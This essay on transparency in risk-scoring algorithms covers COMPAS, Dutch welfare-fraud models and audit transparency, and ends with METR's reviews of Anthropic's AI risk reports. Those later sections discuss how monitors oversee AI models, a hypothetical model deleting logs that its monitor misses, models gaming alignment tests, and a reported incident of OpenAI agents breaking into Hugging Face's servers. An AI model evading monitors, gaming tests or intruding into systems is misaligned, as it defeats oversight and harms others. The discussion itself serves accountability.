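A court can show a formula to the defense without showing it to competitors, much as EU courts can weigh a credit bureau's secrets against a customer's right to an explanation. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York did this in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021). Eight people serving life sentences for crimes they had committed as juveniles said New York's parole board relied on COMPAS without knowing whether their youth counted against them in its scores. The court ordered Northpointe to give their lawyers the statistical models behind two of the scores and the data used to create them.

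The lawyers needed an expert to understand the material and chose Cynthia Rudin. Northpointe objected that giving one of its fiercest critics access would threaten its "very existence". The court granted Rudin access under a protective order that barred her from sharing the material. It reasoned that a leak would cause Northpointe a financial loss that a court could compensate, and would not endanger public safety. That reasoning would not apply to a filter that blocks weapons instructions, because a leak there could endanger the public.

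Companies that make other forensic tools have stayed in business after this kind of disclosure. The developer of TrueAllele, a program for analyzing DNA evidence, told courts that showing its code to defendants could ruin the company. The developer of a rival program, STRmix, lets defendants examine its code under a protective order and, Washington Monthly reports, claims 54% of the US market. A federal judge also ordered New York City to give one defendant the code for the city's own DNA program, and expert witnesses soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

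The protective order in *Flores* kept the material from the public and even from the eight plaintiffs, so it did not help other people with COMPAS scores. In 2020 Rudin and colleagues wrote that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. But in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, Severson (2026) reports that the weights are still proprietary, although the company has published the variables used in each score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research still publishes the PSA's full tables in *How the PSA Works*.

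### Contesting a score and agreeing with it

A score is contestable if people can, for example, find a wrong input, recalculate the result or dispute a factor. Agreeing with a score means accepting that it should influence the decision. Leon's lawyer could get Leon's score corrected from 5 to 2 and still believe that courts should not use the PSA.

Many people rejected such tools even though they could read the PSA's weights. In 2018 more than 100 organizations, including the ACLU and the NAACP, signed a statement questioning whether pretrial risk scores were fair, according to *The Biased Algorithm* (2019). The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) had already published the factors and their weights, and noted that the factors did not include race, ethnicity or geography.

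A score can depend on race even when race is not one of its factors. *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?* studied defendants in four Arizona counties and found that race or ethnicity affected the failure-to-appear score and most of the PSA's factors. The score helped predict who would miss a hearing. But if police arrest members of one group more often for the same behavior, people in that group will tend to have more pending charges and convictions, and the PSA will give them more points. Critics can use the published table to identify the factors that could have this effect, but not to measure how large the effect is.

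A rule that anyone can understand may still seem unfair. Rudin and colleagues tested one that used only age, and by ProPublica's measure it was as unfair as COMPAS. Other researchers, including Chelsea Barabas, have argued that courts should not use risk scores for pretrial release at all, mainly because of unfairness and poor data. Rudin and colleagues disagree, arguing that judges who decide without data are more biased and less consistent, and that a formula is easier to correct than a judge. To settle this, researchers would have to compare judges who use a score with judges who do not, which they can't do from the weights alone.

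Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the PSA, makes a similar case for it in *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*. The organization emphasizes that the tool gives decision-makers consistent information based on research and does not replace a judge's discretion. It also says that using the PSA with other pretrial reforms is associated with better outcomes, but this does not show how much of the improvement comes from the score.

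The effect of a score also depends on how often officials follow it. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. At the New Mexico jail that Severson studied, staff using COMPAS to help decide where to house people overrode it about 4.8% of the time. Neither figure describes judges, who hear arguments from both sides and may depart from a score more often.

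New York's parole board did not always follow COMPAS. Seven of the eight plaintiffs in *Flores* had favorable risk scores when the board refused to release them, while Rodríguez won release despite a bad one. These cases are not a representative sample, so they do not show how often the board disagreed with the scores. New York requires the board to give an individual reason when it departs from a score to refuse release, which makes such disagreements easier to study.

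Courts that use the PSA could likewise record each time a judge departs from the local Release Conditions Matrix. If most people released against the matrix's recommendation came back to court without a new arrest, that would suggest the judges were right to doubt the score in those cases. The records could not show whether judges were right to detain people despite a recommendation to release them, because nobody can observe what those people would have done if released.

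## Dutch fraud detection: from secret indicators to an open model

Fraud investigators have a better argument for secrecy than criminal courts do, because people who hide income from a benefits office might hide it more carefully if they knew what the office checks. Dutch judges, journalists and welfare recipients have challenged this argument. Four Dutch cases differ widely in how much outsiders saw, from almost nothing of the national system SyRI to several versions of the model behind Amsterdam's Smart Check.

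### SyRI: a model that even the court could not see

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) combined government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, pensions and education. The Hague District Court's judgment *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), which struck down the law behind the system, describes how it worked.

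Agencies that wanted to investigate a neighborhood asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI there. A separate body replaced names and addresses with codes and checked the records against a risk model. It then decoded the flagged cases and sent them to government analysts, who chose which deserved investigation. The minister issued a "risk report" on each person the analysts chose and could keep it for two years. Officials did not have to notify people that there was a report on them, though people could ask.

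During the case, the state explained the model's general structure. Each indicator carried points, with more points for less probable circumstances, and a total below a fixed cut-off did not produce a hit. This aggregation rule is much like the messaging service's, but the state did not reveal the points or the cut-off. It gave only a few examples of indicators, such as a welfare recipient having savings in an account that the tax office knew about and the welfare office did not. It withheld the rest, arguing that citizens could adjust their conduct.

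That risk is more serious for some indicators than for others. If claimants learn that the two offices compare bank accounts, some will declare their savings, as the welfare office wants. Others may switch to cash. An earlier Dutch project compared welfare recipients' water use with their registered living arrangements. A couple who pretended to live apart could defeat that check by running the taps in the empty home. The state could have disclosed checks like the one on bank accounts and kept easily faked ones secret, but it withheld the whole model except for its examples.

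The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem, with uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud. It agreed that the government should use new technology to fight fraud, and it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between the benefits of fighting fraud and the intrusion on private life. The court held that the SyRI law failed this test because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

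The state said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and that it had validated the indicators, but the secrecy left the court with no objective information to check either claim. The court also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. Agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court said this was not necessarily disproportionate in itself, but it saw a risk that SyRI would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, because the system could process so much data and used risk profiles. Analysts checked for false positives, but the court considered this insufficient because their method was secret too. The court also objected to the amount of data involved and to the lack of independent review before a project began.

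The court found that nobody outside the government could tell whether SyRI discriminated against anyone, but it did not find that SyRI had done so. On February 5, 2020, it declared the SyRI provisions not binding. The state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organizations that brought the case.

The ruling didn't require the state to publish its model. The court objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", so a law with strong independent review might have survived. The court also refused to order the state to disclose the models from two SyRI projects, noting that the claimants could ask an administrative court instead, so SyRI's opponents won without learning whether the indicators were any good.

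The court also did not decide whether people would have adapted to the indicators. That possibility is a much stronger reason to withhold a model from the public than from judges, since a protective order like the one in *Flores v. Stanford* limits who sees such material.

### Uber and Ola: explanations for accused drivers

Unlike the SyRI claimants, who challenged a law, a group of drivers for the ride companies Uber and Ola asked how the companies' systems had assessed them. They relied on the EU right to information about automated decisions, which also covers credit scores. The drivers worked in the United Kingdom but sued in the Netherlands, and on April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favor in three judgments.

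Uber closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that the drivers received a notice without any personal contact and lost a significant part of their income. A driver who knows only that the company suspects fraud has little to respond to.

The court decided that the right to an explanation covered only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Uber said trained staff had reviewed the accounts, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court considered these reviews merely symbolic. The drivers were therefore entitled to an explanation. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, sets out the standards the court applied.

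| Judgment | Decisions at issue | What the company had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, work and pay | Matching drivers with passengers and setting fares | The factors and their relative weight "at an aggregated level" |
| Uber, closed accounts | Deactivation for alleged fraud | Useful information about the logic of the decision |
| Ola | Fraud probability scores and other automated decisions | Enough information to understand the reasons for a decision |

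The judgment that explicitly mentions weights concerns matching and fares, so it does not establish that a company must disclose the weights in a fraud score. Even for fares, disclosure at an aggregated level does not seem to require exact decision weights. A company could probably comply by explaining, for example, that distance counts for much more than the time of day, without giving a number for either.

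Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that they also said disclosing information about fraud allegations would undermine their platforms' security. The court found that neither argument justified withholding everything. Dutch law lets a company withhold information to protect other people's rights, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. As Metikoš explains, the court thought the companies could protect their secrets well enough by giving partial information.

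This is close to Cofone and Strandburg's view that operators should have to say which details are dangerous to disclose. Suppose a driver's fraud score is high mainly because the phone's location often doesn't match the route. If told this, an honest driver with a faulty phone could show that it had misreported other trips too. A dishonest driver would learn to keep the location consistent, but might have guessed that already. Knowing the exact number of mismatches that closes an account would help the dishonest driver more, and the company could keep that number secret.

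The judgments gave drivers a legal right, but drivers did not get answers immediately. Eurofound notes that a further ruling in October 2023 found that Uber had failed to comply. Metikoš also criticizes the right for covering only fully automated decisions, because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final choice. The EU Court of Justice partly closed this gap with its SCHUFA ruling later in 2023.

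Under the Amsterdam court's narrower reading, a company could avoid explaining its algorithm by giving a human reviewer real power to overrule it. Such a reviewer might also help a wrongly accused driver, if the reviewer listens to the driver's side.

### Rotterdam: testing the model itself

The drivers could ask only about their own cases, but in Rotterdam, journalists obtained a complete welfare-fraud model and ran thousands of people's records through it. The city had used versions of the model since 2017 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year it investigated an average of about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some investigations involved document checks, and others led to home visits.

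*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports got the model through nearly two years of freedom-of-information requests and negotiations. The newsroom published its investigation with the magazine WIRED. Rotterdam first released the source code, the list of inputs with their relative importance, and its own performance reports. In 2022, it agreed to release the trained model. The journalists asked dozens of cities, and none of the others gave them this much.

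Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead. But the charts' underlying code contained the real records, without names or other direct identifiers. The published figures imply that there were about 12,700 of them. The city later confirmed that including them was a mistake. Feathers (2023) stresses in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* how much the investigation depended on this accident.

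The model used 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether the person was female, and produced a number. The model combined these numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. The trees contained up to 4,500 tests in all, so there was no short table of weights to publish.

The journalists first tested the model by comparing the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. For a second test, they copied the whole dataset, gave everyone in each copy the same value for one characteristic, and scored the copies. For gender, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, so any difference between a person's two scores came from gender alone. They treated the top 10% of scores in the training data as high-risk.

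| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Almost 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group | 1.09 times, with one child |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |

A list of factors would have shown that the model used parenthood, gender and language, but not that most of the difference in scores between parents and non-parents came from other characteristics associated with having children. Other characteristics also partly hid the effect of gender, since women's scores rose more when the journalists changed only gender.

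Even the list of inputs by importance, which put age first by a wide margin, did not show whether being young raised or lowered a score. Braun and colleagues ran the model and found that it gave younger people higher scores. This strong effect was based on very few examples. People under 27 made up almost 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training dataset would have contained about 880 of them, but the actual dataset had 52.

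The effect of one characteristic could also depend on another. Being a woman added an average of 0.018 to the score of someone with children and 0.022 to the score of someone without, whereas in a weighted sum it would add the same amount to both. The model was more than five times as likely to flag people when the journalists gave everyone the characteristics of a migrant mother as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man. Strangely, the fictional migrant worker whom the journalists tested scored slightly higher because caseworkers were less likely to write comments about the attitude of people with poor Dutch.

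Rotterdam's internal reports showed that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. Random checks had found some kind of violation in about 21% of cases. If the model found 50% more, 100 investigations would uncover about 32 violations, and the other 68 people would have done nothing wrong. The city's code included a script to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

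The tests could not establish whether the model's scores were unfair in every sense. The journalists did not know which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could not check whether groups with higher scores committed more fraud. Some of their invented people may also have had combinations of characteristics that are rare in real life. Rotterdam nevertheless accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had indicated the same.

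Openness helped people find and explain errors in Rotterdam's model, but the city had already paused it in 2021. According to a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city did so after government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The disclosure also supported academic research, such as an analysis of the system by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025).

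Rotterdam could release the model with little fear of gaming because it was no longer in use. The city declined to share details of the replacement it was developing. Waiting until a system is retired to disclose it is too late for the people already investigated under it, and can also expose the system that replaces it. About 70% of the variables in Rotterdam's 2017–2018 model were still in the 2020–2021 version, so publishing the older one would have revealed much of its successor.

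### Amsterdam: an interpretable model and its bias tests

Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating Rotterdam's mistakes and its own. It had once used the "fraudescorekaart" (fraud scorecard), a crude spreadsheet-based tool that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used over two decades, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. In 2019, Amsterdam began to design a replacement, Smart Check, which would decide which new welfare applications deserved investigation. The city aimed to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of applications with real problems.

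Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that people can see what raised a score. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It sent applications that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

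When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city complied immediately. Privacy law prevented it from handing over applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results. The first model's results for Dutch citizens and other applicants show that whether a model counts as biased depends heavily on how bias is defined.

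| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among applicants who needed no investigation, share it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among flagged applicants, share who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but on the fourth, flags were more likely to be mistakes for Dutch applicants. No adjustment can equalize all four when the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

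The city also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which few operators do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias from the model and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. A critic who examined only the model would have missed that the existing process was biased too.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. These training weights differ from the decision weights in the final score. Among applications that had deserved investigation, the city gave more influence to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved it. The gap in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap in how often a flag was mistaken grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents.

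### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that earlier tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, but this advantage disappeared in the pilot. The model flagged more applicants than the old process instead of fewer, and it was no better at identifying those who needed investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

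The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the 3,400 past investigations in the training data had uncovered something worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to predict too many problems. Lighthouse Reports notes that raising the threshold could easily have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias was harder to explain, and people could not predict it even though they could read every feature in the model.

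The project's manager, Paul de Koning, and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticize him. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose biases it had measured.

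The city found the most important faults itself by testing the system on real cases. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports discovered that the pilot version was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked. But they had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Publication did not keep the public fully informed either. The city had described Smart Check in the government's Algorithm Register, under the title *Researchworthiness*, listing the kinds of data it used and the human checks that followed a flag. As of September 2025, the entry marked the system as out of use but still included the claims that it could judge applications better than a staff member and treated most groups more equally than the existing process did. The pilot had failed to confirm the first claim and cast serious doubt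 on the second, so someone who relied on the entry would have trusted the model too much.

### Why welfare recipients still said no

Amsterdam also presented its plans to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's comments, the city reduced the number of variables in the model and removed those that might introduce bias, including age. But the council opposed the project throughout. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

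In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to score every applicant, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. Members also feared discrimination and wanted the city to work on problems they considered more urgent, such as the rising cost of living and the endless paperwork recipients face. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association worried that officials would use the system to "hide themselves behind digital walls".

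Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had similar doubts. He argued that correcting the model for nationality would not protect people in smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain neighborhoods. More fundamentally, he questioned whether a city may use data about past behavior to judge what its citizens will do, which the city could not settle by explaining the model's 15 features.

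De Koning thought the council would never have supported Smart Check, partly because earlier scandals had left its members afraid of another. He may be right, but the city had asked them to help improve the system without giving them the power to reject it. Amsterdam's elected city council had no real choice either. It learned of the pilot only in the month the city planned to start it, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing councilors instead of asking them to vote.

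The pilot confirmed the recipients' fear of bias, so their distrust did not come only from failing to understand the model. The caseworkers whom the city returned to were biased too, as van der Vliet acknowledged. More information about the weights would probably not have won the recipients over. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which even a right to appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

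### Whether disclosure increased fraud

No one measured fraud before and after disclosure in any of the four cases, so they don't show whether openness helps people cheat. The SyRI model stayed secret. The Uber and Ola judgments required only partial explanations to particular drivers. Rotterdam had stopped using its model before releasing it, and Amsterdam's pilot ended within months.

The features in Smart Check suggest that the danger of disclosing them would have been limited. Applicants cannot easily change the city's record of their earlier benefits or addresses. They could understate their assets, but cheats already have a reason to do that, because assets affect whether they qualify for welfare. An honest applicant who learned that several registered addresses raised the score could check the record for mistakes. The published threshold would have been more useful to a cheat, who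 could have tried different answers on a copy of the model.

A city that publishes a working model could test whether disclosure increases violations by continuing to investigate a random sample of recipients, as Rotterdam did. If the share of violations in the sample rose after publication, but did not rise in similar cities that kept their models secret, disclosure would be a likely cause. Counting violations only among people the model flags would miss those who used the published model to avoid being flagged.

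## Disclosure to auditors instead of the public

Outsiders examined Rotterdam's welfare model after the city had stopped using it, and Amsterdam's while the city was still testing it. An operator that fears that people will game a live system can instead show the rule only to a few inspectors. Talbert calls this audit transparency, as opposed to operational transparency, which shows the criteria to the people the system judges. Under audit transparency, the messaging service would show an inspector the three weights and the threshold of 0.6. The football secretary would learn that an algorithm had flagged her account, what kinds of information it used and how to appeal, and the spammer would learn no more than she did.

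### Trusting the auditor

Talbert would also require operators to tell regulators, but not the public, about statistically significant differences in how a system treats groups. Regulators would receive figures like Amsterdam's on wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants before anyone complained, but the applicants might never see those figures.

The Regulatory Review cites the US Census Bureau's research data centers as a precedent. They show that controlled access is practical, since approved researchers work there with confidential records that never become public. But a company that lets auditors inspect its product has more to lose from what they find than the bureau does from researchers' findings.

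The main objection is that the public must then trust the auditor. Suppose one in ten safety filters has a serious fault. If a careful auditor approves 95% of the sound filters and 20% of the faulty ones, an approved filter has a 2.3% chance of being faulty. If the auditor approves everything, the chance stays at 10%. The public sees the same approval in both cases, so it needs to know something about how the auditor works to judge how much to trust that approval.

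Talbert considers a related objection, that regulators may fail to act and that people need the criteria to bring their own legal challenges. He replies that publishing the criteria shifts enforcement onto people who aren't accountable for the outcome, and that governments should instead strengthen auditors and the right to challenge decisions. This is a good answer where strong auditors exist, but elsewhere someone like Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner whose form had a wrong answer, would have to wait until there were some.

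### METR's October review

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

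Those safeguards include automated monitors that review what models have done inside the company and classifiers that block some actions before they happen. Both oversee AI models instead of people. Because AI models train on public text, a monitored model may learn what its operator publishes about the monitor.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf. They read the internal version of the report, which included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version. The examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

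Auditors who see examples of a system's failures may trust it less than the public does, even if every published figure is correct. Suppose a company reports that its monitor caught 95 of 100 staged violations. The internal report describes the five misses, and in all five the model deleted a log file. An auditor who read that report would doubt the monitor more than someone who knew only the 95% figure, because the monitor had missed something easy to catch. Publishing the five cases would let outsiders reach the same conclusion, but it would also show attackers what to try.

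METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. It thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because the safeguards or training were good enough. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason the risk is low matters more here than the verdict that it is low. If good safeguards kept the risk low, they might also contain the next model, but if the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the reassurance may end as soon as Anthropic trains a more capable one. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would probably trust the monitoring too much.

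METR describes this review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers could test Anthropic's reasoning, but they had no separate records to check whether its account of the monitoring was complete. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusion.

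METR had previously agreed with an Anthropic conclusion but found its evidence insufficient. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

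The May review also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one, and METR expected the company to revise the public report. Readers of a summary can rarely find that kind of mistake. In a March review of the same model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) had also seen five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version.

### Redacted evidence on the speed of research

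In November METR published a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It is a good test of disclosure to auditors because METR saw so much that the public did not, although the study does not concern a filter or a score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic also gave METR internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

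*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two or how unsure Anthropic was.

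METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

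Readers can still check part of the argument. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. That range is about as wide as METR's final one, so the secret evidence does not seem to have reduced the uncertainty much. This is probably because, as METR says, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

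Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Concern about rivals also motivated Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Talbert's argument for secrecy is different because it concerns people who change their behavior to beat a rule, and nobody could game a measurement of Anthropic's past research. A company that withholds evidence for competitive reasons needs to show that the details would help a competitor, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them.

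Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, objects more generally to relying on auditors. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make standardized claims about losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to game them. If experts reach their conclusions from secret evidence, other researchers can't criticize the methods or develop them into standards.

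Her objection is weaker for narrow questions. An auditor can verify that the messaging service gives sending rate a weight of 0.5, because everyone agrees on what would count as an error. Whether the risk from a new AI model is "low" depends much more on judgment, so the public has a better reason to ask for the evidence.

METR's access gave the public a warning it would not otherwise have had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models,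 so the filing does not show that METR persuaded the company.

### Access, independence and freedom to publish

An auditor who sees only what the company has written can miss what it left out. In October, Anthropic began to give METR what it calls "employee-like access". According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and they have company hardware and a workspace. The report also states that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

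| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October review of misalignment risk | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| November study of research speed | Unreleased models' scores, training metrics, interviews | Redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could say so |
| Access announced in October | Nearly the same tools as Anthropic's risk team | No veto over the risk analysis |

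More access did not lead to more public evidence. METR published its lightweight review without redactions, while Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the deeper one. This makes sense, because an auditor who sees more confidential material has more that a company will want to redact. The right to disclose redactions is valuable here because it let METR report whether its findings depended on the missing material and describe some of it in general terms, so readers at least knew where they were relying on METR's word.

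Even in the November study, Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and what staff told it. An auditor of a safety filter would need more than this, because the most useful test is to try to get a harmful request past the filter.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what the company thinks an evaluator needs, including expertise and independence. An evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyze data.

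*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant normally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. He also thinks METR has too few staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

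METR's later work partly answers this criticism. Its reviews in October and November openly criticized Anthropic's evidence, so the social ties did not prevent it from publishing unwelcome conclusions, though they may still have softened its judgments in ways outsiders cannot detect. Gyges's point about authority still holds, because a bank supervisor can issue legally binding orders, while METR can only inform people and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a government will act.

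### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Auditors also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. They were later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

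*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, one of the three, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni, another of the three, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

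OpenAI disputes this. On October 9 it said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

The public cannot tell from these statements who is right. If the researchers broke clear rules, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act, because companies will show auditors less if confidential material gets out by other routes. The protective order that let Cynthia Rudin study COMPAS similarly gave her access on condition of confidentiality. If the researchers only spoke candidly to an evaluator OpenAI had invited, the company punished them for helping the audit.

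The dismissals could discourage other staff in either case. The researchers wrote that they feared communications about the firings had made people inside the company less willing to disagree openly. Employees who do not know what the dismissed staff shared, or which rule they broke, may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator very little. Anthropic's staff gave METR about fifteen interviews for its November study, and such interviews are much less useful if people are afraid of saying the wrong thing. Companies could reduce this fear by telling staff in advance, in writing, what they may discuss with an evaluator and whom to ask when they are unsure.

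### What the rules require

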